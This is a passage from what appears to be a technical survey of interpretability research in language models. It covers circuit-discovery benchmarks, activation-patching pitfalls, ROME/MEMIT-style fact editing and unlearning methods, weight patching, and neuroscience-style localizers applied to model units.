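| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, patching from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |

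EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, but the first two columns of scores rank the methods differently. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, yet it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than a random order did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. These scores are a reason not to treat faithfulness as a substitute for finding the true circuit, though they don't prove that faithful circuits are wrong, because the two columns come from different models.

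CMD is also less sensitive to small circuits than it may appear. Because the integral weights all values of k equally, circuits with more than 10% of the edges determine 90% of the score. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more, the benchmark's approximation of the integral would give a CMD of 0.015, better than any score in the table. Yet Hanna and colleagues found circuits for subject-verb agreement that needed less than 1% of the edges.

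The choice of ablation method also matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for circuit discovery, cites evidence that changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests the scores themselves by checking whether a score can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher.

Later entries improved on the benchmark's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight new methods for finding circuits. Averaging the edge scores of four methods raised CPR for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Because this CPR is so far above 1, the combined method is better at finding helpful edges but not at describing what the model does. Another team lowered CMD slightly on some tasks but did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions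 in Llama-3.1 (a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

The benchmark's other track tests whether researchers can find the part of an activation that represents one variable, such as the country a city is in. They copy the candidate part from a run on another city into the current run. The model should then change its answers about the country but not about the continent or language. Half the test prompts are about the country, so copying nothing would give the expected answer about half the time.

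The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space by training them to make this swap succeed. For countries in Gemma-2, DAS was right 57% of the time on average across layers and 67% in the best layer, compared with 53% and 65% for choosing among single units and 49% and 56% for choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder. A later entry added a nonlinear function to DAS during training and raised the average for countries in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%.

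Arad and colleagues warn that more flexible methods of this kind may find variables that the model does not contain. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sufficiently flexible nonlinear mappings to get perfect swap accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Running the same search on an untrained model is therefore a useful control, because success there would mean that the result reflects the search more than the model.

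### Placing knowledge instead of searching for it

Instead of searching for knowledge after training, developers can try to decide where it goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a small change to the training step. Normally, each piece of text x produces a gradient g that may change every weight θ. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask:

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ g

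Here η is the step size, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m(x) is 1 for the weights that the text x may change and 0 for the rest. If the mask lets text about landmarks change only one block of neurons, whatever the model learns from that text has to go into that block. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and routed those about forests to extra neurons. Deleting these neurons made the model much worse at forest stories. Routing also worked when they labelled only some of the forest stories, because related material from the unlabelled ones tended to end up in the extra neurons too.

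Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to confine biology knowledge to assigned weights while training a model on Wikipedia, then removed those weights. Restoring that knowledge through further training took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method for removing knowledge from an already trained model.

Boglioni and colleagues used gradient masks to control which individual weights learned a piece of knowledge, so that they could check claims about its location against a known answer. They added invented people's personal details to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the weights (apart from those in a few excluded layers), and let the text about a group change only that group's weights. Ordinary text could still change all the weights.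 They then ran three existing methods for making a model forget, and used AUROC to check whether these methods mainly changed the weights that held the details.

For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the localization methods scored above 0.515, barely better than chance. One of them still made the model forget almost as well as a method given the right weights, which scored 0.915. But when the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, the model edited using the right weights leaked the fewest "forgotten" addresses.

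This test puts methods that work with whole layers at a disadvantage, because the planted weights are scattered evenly and every layer where planting was allowed holds about the same share. When the researchers checked precision within the components that two of the methods had selected, it was no better. But the result concerns the precision of changes to single weights, so it does not contradict evidence that ordinary training concentrates recall in certain layers. Gradient routing can't settle that question either, because it shows where developers can put knowledge rather than where training would have put it.

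### When later layers compensate

Even an exact patching experiment can mislead about an ordinary model. One reason is self-repair, in which later layers make up for what an ablation removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in their 2023 paper *The Hydra Effect*. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on another prompt.

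If c is what a layer adds directly to the logit of the answer, and Δc is the change in what each later layer adds, then ignoring normalization

change in logit = −c + sum of later Δc

If the later layers did not react, the logit would fall by c. McGrath and colleagues found that it often fell by much less. Another attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so dropout could not have caused this compensation.

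Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on general text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Some of it comes from the final normalization rather than a backup mechanism. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream vector shorter, and the normalization then scales up everything that remains. This rescaling alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

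Researchers can detect self-repair by repeating the ablation while holding all later components at their values from the clean run. If the logit now falls much further, the later layers were compensating. Researchers can also ablate the component together with the ones suspected of replacing it. A weak ablation result means only that the model can do without the component on these prompts. The component may still supply most of the answer in a normal run, and the run with later components held fixed gives an estimate of how much it supplies directly.

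### When a patch opens an unused pathway

Patching a single direction can create the opposite error, a strong effect in a place the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It can be shown with three coordinates, (a, b, c):

- a differs between landmarks, but no later layer reads it.
- b affects the answer, but is always 0 on real prompts.
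- c differs between landmarks and affects the answer.

Let the score for "Seattle" over "Paris" be 2b + c for a state (a, b, c). The Space Needle run has the state (1, 0, 1) and a score of 1, while the Eiffel Tower run has the state (−1, 0, −1) and a score of −1. Suppose researchers patch only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the Space Needle run into the Eiffel Tower run. The two states differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0), and the new state is (0, 1, −1). Its score is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as in the clean Space Needle run.

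The patch appears to have found where the model represents the landmark, but the direction leaves out c, the only coordinate that normally carries this information to the answer. Instead, the difference in a, which the rest of the model doesn't use, has pushed b to a value it never normally takes. Grant and colleagues call this a pernicious divergence. A method such as DAS can find directions like this one because its training rewards any direction that changes the answer as intended.

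Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the neuron activations of one MLP layer in GPT-2 small that strongly influenced which name the model chose in the indirect object identification task, but patching the whole layer had little effect. They also found such directions for factual recall.

Two controls follow from the example. The first is to enlarge the patch. Copying both a and b in full gives (1, 0, −1), which leaves the score at −1, so an effect that disappears under the larger patch is suspicious. The second is to remove the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, here a. That leaves only b, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part of their direction in GPT-2, most of its effect disappeared.

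In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable can also meet it. They also attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The two groups therefore disagree about how often DAS goes wrong and whether these tests can identify the errors. Their disagreement does not affect the arithmetic of the example, in which a successful patch uses an otherwise inactive pathway. If a direction fails the controls, researchers can still say that changing it steers the model's answer, but not that the model normally represents the information there.

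### When several circuits fit equally well

A circuit can pass every test of sufficiency and still have rivals. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h₁ is 1 if A or B is 1.
- h₂ is 1 if both are 1.
- h₃ is 1 if only A is 1.
- h₄ is 1 if only B is 1.

The network outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5.

| A | B | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Total |
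|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If researchers set h₃ and h₄ to their values on the input (0, 0), which are both 0, the other two units still give every answer correctly. If they fix those two units in the same way instead, h₃ and h₄ also give every answer correctly. Each pair is therefore an accurate circuit, but the two circuits share no units, and one checks for "at least one, but not both" while the other checks for "only the first, or only the second".

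In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for competing explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could fit several algorithms, and that one algorithm could match several different parts of the same network. Since even these small networks had no unique explanation, a language model's greater size alone is no reason to expect one there.

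Wang and colleagues' completeness test would catch the problem in the example, because the full network still works without h₁ and h₂. Researchers can also look for inputs on which a circuit and the full model disagree. Neither test can distinguish two algorithms that assign different meanings to the same units but predict the same result for every intervention tried. In that case, the evidence shows only that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested inputs, with the chosen ablation. To call it the model's mechanism, researchers would need evidence against the alternatives.

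A single method can also give different circuits when researchers repeat the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), from the same group, treats a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. When the researchers ran EAP-IG on resampled and paraphrased prompts and with different settings, the structure of the resulting circuits varied considerably. More prompts can reduce the sampling error, but they cannot remove the ambiguity in the four-unit network, where two circuits would fit even if all the measurements were exact.

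One team in the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe saw the same instability in single edges. Some edges had a positive EAP-IG score on one prompt and a negative one on another from the same task. The team recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the prompts and kept only edges whose sign was consistent. Reporting how often each edge recurs across resamples would let readers distinguish a circuit's stable edges from those that depend on the sample.

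## Does knowing where a fact is recalled tell us where to change it?

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so it could not show that the middle MLP layers store facts in their weights. Meng and colleagues tested that part of their hypothesis by trying to write new facts into one of these layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single matrix so that the model completes, for example, "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". If such edits worked best where tracing had found the fact, developers could use tracing to choose where to correct an outdated fact or remove a dangerous one without retraining the model.

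### The ROME edit

ROME edits W, the second of an MLP layer's two weight matrices, which turns the neuron activations into the layer's output. The method treats the vector of all these activations as a key, k, and the output, Wk, as the value stored under that key. (Geva and colleagues used "key" for the input weights of a single neuron, which is a different thing.)

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which means that

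W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

Adding a fact means finding a new matrix W′ that keeps this error as small as possible while satisfying W′k = v exactly. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for that constraint, the condition becomes

W′ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k = v gives

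Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the output the researchers want and the one the layer gives now. The edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. Nobody can list all the keys a model has learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for this key, so Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and

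W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [2, 0]] = [[0, 0], [2, 1]]

The new matrix returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for the perpendicular key (0, 1). But it now also returns (0, 2) for the key (0.6, 0.8), which it used to return unchanged. This key overlaps with the edited one, so it receives 60% of the change, which in this example is enough to give it the edited fact's value.

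C limits this interference for common keys. If the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times, the same formulas give (0.6, 0.8) only about 9% of the change. But the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, now shifts by 64% of the change in the opposite direction.

For a real edit, the researchers have to find k and v. They put the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, record the neuron activations at the name's last token, and use the average as k. To find v, they search for a vector that makes the model predict the new object when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The weights don't change until the researchers apply the formula.

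On zsRE, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, and 88.1% when the question was paraphrased. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well, at 99.6% and 82.1%. CounterFact is harder because its new facts are false and have low probability under the model, and because it also tests subjects similar to the edited one. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one and, for similar subjects, how often it still gave the true object the higher probability.

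| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to paraphrases without much damage to facts about similar subjects. The scores behind this comparison count any preference for the new object, however slight. On average, ROME made the new object's probability 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's on the edited prompt and 62.7 points higher on paraphrases.

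### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak that causal tracing had found for MLP layers. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Both of those peaks are averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the two methods also agree about individual facts. For each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, they ran ROME separately at nine of the 28 layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability it achieved:

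rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues predicted the rewrite score across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to the prediction.

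However, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last (layer 28), so there was little variation to predict. The large figure for the choice of layer probably reflects failures at layer 28 more than differences among the other layers. The result does not depend on this limited variation, because Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE dataset, and with tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token.

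Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds, which they illustrate with a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

| Edit | Input | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual edit) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make likely whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy |
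| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Make "Spain" likely |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing because both try to restore the right answer from a noisy subject. The researchers tested each kind of edit with ROME, two forms of fine-tuning, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once and spreads its changes over several layers. The tracing effect was most strongly linked to editing success when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did, and editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the trace still worked better.

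Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry the fact, whereas editing depends on where a change of weights can best alter the answer, which could be a layer that had no part in the original recall. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum. If several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit in another layer that adds 6 to the logit of "Paris" can outweigh them without changing what they store. ROME is well suited to this because it picks v for its effect on the final answer. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

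They still see some value in tracing because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Some of the mismatch may come from the traces themselves, which can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 under different wordings. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but this variation makes it hard to choose one layer to edit, because the edit should hold for every wording.

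Park and Jo compared tracing and editing layer by layer in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Park and Jo compared averages, as Meng and colleagues did, so LLaDA's high correlation does not conflict with the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J.

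### A successful edit at a random location

Researchers often argue in the other direction, taking a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right component. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on a broad competence, the tendency to answer truthfully. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

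Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers, then added a fixed direction to each head's output. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

They then used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train small changes to the chosen heads, looking for the best possible change at each location instead of applying a fixed one. Training changes to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention layers of the whole model, but the random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, changing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had scored highly in the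 probe test.

The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers scored the model on fixed multiple-choice answers rather than on text it generated. But the experiment greatly weakens the original argument. A component can be a good place to control a behaviour without being where the model normally produces it, so researchers who report a successful edit should also report how well the best edit to other components works.

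### Edits that are harder to undo

None of these comparisons tested whether the old fact was still in the model after the edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization helps remove the old fact if researchers locate the right step. Methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because many facts share them. Editing those components could block one way of retrieving the fact without removing it from the model.

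They therefore looked for the earlier lookup step, in which MLP layers add attributes to the subject's representation. For the athletes from *Fact Finding*, they chose the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rose fastest. For CounterFact, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly, then to find the MLP layers that feed them. They fine-tuned only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and compared this with fine-tuning components chosen by tracing, by attribution patching or at random. Most of these comparisons used the same number of trainable weights.

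In one task, the researchers edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport. They trained the models on sentence completion, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to the new format, beating the other localization methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts when causal tracing had guided the edit, and about 20% when the edit had targeted the lookup layers. Since the retraining did not include the tested athletes, the recovered facts must have survived the edit in some form. In models edited using causal tracing, a probe could also still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect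 accuracy.

The probe result partly follows from the method, because the researchers also used probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have this weakness. But editing the lookup layers had only a small advantage when the researchers changed the sport of every player in one sport, and the retraining test was informative for only one task, because on CounterFact the models relearned almost nothing regardless of which layers had been edited.

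Guo and colleagues present their work as qualifying Hase and colleagues' result, and the two are compatible. Many layers can be edited to change the answer to one prompt, but fewer work if the new answer must also hold when the format changes and the old answer must not come back.

### Erasing a concept through its features

Some developers want a model to forget a whole subject, such as uranium. Editing facts one by one would always miss some. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) proposes PISCES, which removes a concept from the value vectors of MLP neurons. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the concept's features in these vectors. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, so an SAE trained on those outputs can also split a single value vector into features.

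The researchers first multiply each feature's direction by the model's output matrix and keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens belong to the concept, checking the selection by hand. They then find the neurons whose value vectors contain these features most strongly. Finally, they set the features to negative values in those vectors and rebuild the vectors. They change only these neurons because each rebuilt vector contains a small error, and many such errors would damage the model.

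They tested the method on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages of the unedited model's scores. ELM and RMU are methods that fine-tune a model to forget. The last column gives the accuracy on the erased concept after the researchers trained the model further on text about it, with the answers to the test questions removed.

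| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES and RMU scored almost the same before retraining, which restored nearly everything RMU had suppressed but only about two-thirds of what PISCES had. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT resisted retraining about as well as PISCES (52.1 against 51.5), but it had also lowered the general knowledge score to 56.9. Resistance to relearning can therefore indicate a damaged model as well as a clean erasure.

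The results depend on how well the SAE captures the concept. They were best for concepts such as golf and baseball, which had clear features, and worse for uranium, which did not. PISCES also leaves attention heads unchanged, although these may hold some of the knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared methods on eight concepts and found that none was consistently best on open-ended questions. In Gemma, the remaining accuracy was 6.5% with PISCES, 8.2% with RMU and 2.5% with a method called CRISP. In Llama, it was between 4.8% and 5.5% with all three.

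The PISCES results are weaker evidence for localization than the experiment by Guo and colleagues, which kept the training method fixed and varied the components. PISCES differs from competing methods in both where and how it changes the weights. Setting a feature to a negative value also does more than delete it, because the neuron then pushes the model away from the concept.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

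If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. Researchers call such consequences of an edit its ripple effects. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) cites several earlier studies that found models do not necessarily use an edited fact when they reason.

ROME's design suggests some reasons. The enriched representation of a subject contains many attributes, but the search for v targets only the answer about the city, so the country need not change too. The edit also takes effect only when something close to the key k appears in the edited layer, which normally happens at the last token of the name. A question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" does not contain the name. If the model identifies the tower in a later layer, the computation has already passed the edited weights.

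An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This matches the one-way lookups that Chughtai and colleagues connected with the reversal curse.

Editing one fact can lead a model to invent others. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. That claim fits the new fact but doesn't follow from it, and they warn that edited models will make plausible guesses without evidence. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new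 fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), a paper on merging edits from several users, researchers have repeatedly found that a series of edits gradually degrades unrelated knowledge and general language ability. As the two-dimensional example shows, this can happen because each edit shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one.

### Choosing directions that do no harm

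MEMIT handles this interference with a compromise. If K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, K₀ holds keys to preserve and Δ is the change to the weights, it minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures how far the layer's output is from the new values, the second measures how much its output changes for the old keys, and λ sets the balance between them. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead requires the second term to be zero. It multiplies the change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every old key stays exactly the same.

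In the earlier example, suppose the key to preserve is (0.6, 0.8). The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.8, −0.6), which gives

P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]

The projected edit no longer affects (0.6, 0.8), but the edited key (1, 0) receives only 64% of the intended change, so the layer returns (0.36, 1.28) instead of (0, 2). *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that, in general, the more a new fact's key overlaps with the keys of existing knowledge, the more the projection can weaken the edit. AlphaEdit solves for the best change within the permitted directions, so it could make up for the loss with a larger change, but it also penalizes large changes. If the new key lay entirely within the protected directions, no permitted change could insert the fact.

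The guarantee also depends on K₀. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the method computes a finite set of permitted directions once, from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge. In practice, AlphaEdit protects the directions in which the sampled keys are largest and treats the rest as free, although real keys extend slightly into those free directions. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting leakage, meaning the unintended change in the layer's outputs for existing knowledge, in Llama-3-8B. The leakage grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. Small leaks matter because they add up. If each edit shifted a stored value by 0.1% of its length in the same direction, 1,000 edits would shift it by its whole length. If the directions were random, the total shift would be only about 3%.

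AlphaEdit also did poorly at erasing whole concepts. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Llama kept 73.6% of its accuracy on the target concept, while its general knowledge fell to 80.7% of the original level. These tests fall outside AlphaEdit's intended use, which is changing single facts, but they show that a projection meant to protect other knowledge does not always do so.

*CrispEdit* (2026) protects the model's capabilities instead of a sample of one layer's outputs. It measures how sharply the loss on general tasks curves in each direction of weight space, and allows changes only in directions where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose changing two weights by a and b raises this loss by 100a² + 0.01b². Changing the first weight by 1 raises the loss by 100, while the same change to the second raises it by only 0.01, so an edit should change the second. Computing all the curvatures is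 impossible for a model with billions of weights, so the method approximates them with K-FAC.

AlphaEdit's projection and CrispEdit's curvature both describe what else an edit would disturb, not where the model stores the fact to be changed. This fits Hase and colleagues' conclusion that where best to edit a fact is a separate question from where the model recalls it.

### Patching weights instead of activations

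Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address the gap between activations and weights directly. Their method copies weights instead of activations. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version that further training has made better at something. Researchers give both models the same input, replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the trained version, and check how much of the difference between the models this recovers:

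score(c) = [F(base with c replaced) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

The formula has the same form as the recovered share in activation patching, but the two can give different results. Suppose training changed a neuron in layer 3, and a head in layer 15 passes on the neuron's signal. Copying the head's activation from the trained model into the original model would recover the behaviour, and so would copying the neuron's weights. Copying the head's weights would recover nothing, because training didn't change them.

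Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, a broad skill with no single right next token. For F, they averaged the differences in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with and without an instruction to get one direction, then measured how closely the model's state matched it. They treated each attention head and each MLP neuron as a component. Testing every neuron exactly would take too long, so they screened the neurons with the gradient estimate from attribution patching, applied to changes in weights instead of activations.

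The components whose weights mattered most were in the early layers. Heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into text. The researchers also used the scores to help merge several specialized models into one, which performed better on average than models merged with the other methods they compared. This is evidence that the scores help identify which weights matter, but it does not test the three-stage account.

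Replacing one component at a time can miss weights that work only in combination, as denoising does in an AND circuit. The method also finds only what differs between the two models. Researchers could apply it to a single fact by training a copy of a model on that fact and patching the changed weights back one component at a time. That would show where the extra training stored the new fact, which might not be where the original training stored the old ones.

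## Can localizers from brain imaging find the units behind a whole domain of knowledge?

No single prompt can elicit a model's competence in a whole domain, such as understanding sentences, the way one can elicit a single fact. Neuroscientists look for the brain regions behind such competences with functional localizers, short experiments that compare the brain's responses to two kinds of stimuli. Several groups have tried the same method on language models.

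### How a localizer works in the brain

In the language localizer that Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2010, volunteers in an MRI scanner read sentences and lists of non-words. Both contain strings of letters, so subtracting the response to non-words from the response to sentences removes most of the activity that comes from seeing and reading letters. Only the sentences have meaning and grammar, and the regions that respond more strongly to them make up the volunteer's language network. Because this method defines the network by what regions do, researchers don't have to assume that it has exactly the same boundaries in everyone.

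Other localizers work the same way. The multiple demand network, which supports attention and working memory, responds more to hard problems than to easy ones. To find the network that supports theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, researchers compare stories in which a character believes something false with stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story require the reader to distinguish an outdated representation from reality, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks.

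A stronger response does not prove that a region is necessary. Some of the evidence that the language network is necessary for language comes from people with brain damage confined to these areas. They have serious difficulty with language but largely keep their arithmetic, reasoning and theory of mind. But Hanna and colleagues note that this account of the language network is controversial, partly because it relies heavily on fMRI, the imaging method behind most localizers.

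### From brain regions to units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the stimuli that neuroscientists use: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the residual stream at the last token after every transformer block. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates after each, so this gave them 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions using Welch's t-test:

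t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. If a unit averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 and 240 stimuli in each condition, then t = 0.5 / √(2/240) ≈ 5.5. The researchers ranked all the units by t and called the top 1% (about 1,311 units) the model's language network.

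This selection needs only 480 runs of the model, no matter how many units the model has. But it always returns 1% of the units, whether or not the model has a language network. The units are also less separate than brain regions. A large value in one coordinate of the residual stream can persist through many blocks and count as a different unit after each block. Setting such a unit to zero erases what every earlier layer wrote to that coordinate.

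### Removing the language units

To test whether the selected units matter, AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero in ten models. With 1% of its units zeroed this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". It still completed the phrase correctly when the same number of randomly chosen units were zeroed instead.

The researchers then measured performance on two grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader test of language understanding. Ablating only the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in the Llama model, lowered the average score by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which by convention is a large effect. For random units, d was 0.1. Within GLUE, performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tasks that involve drawing inferences.

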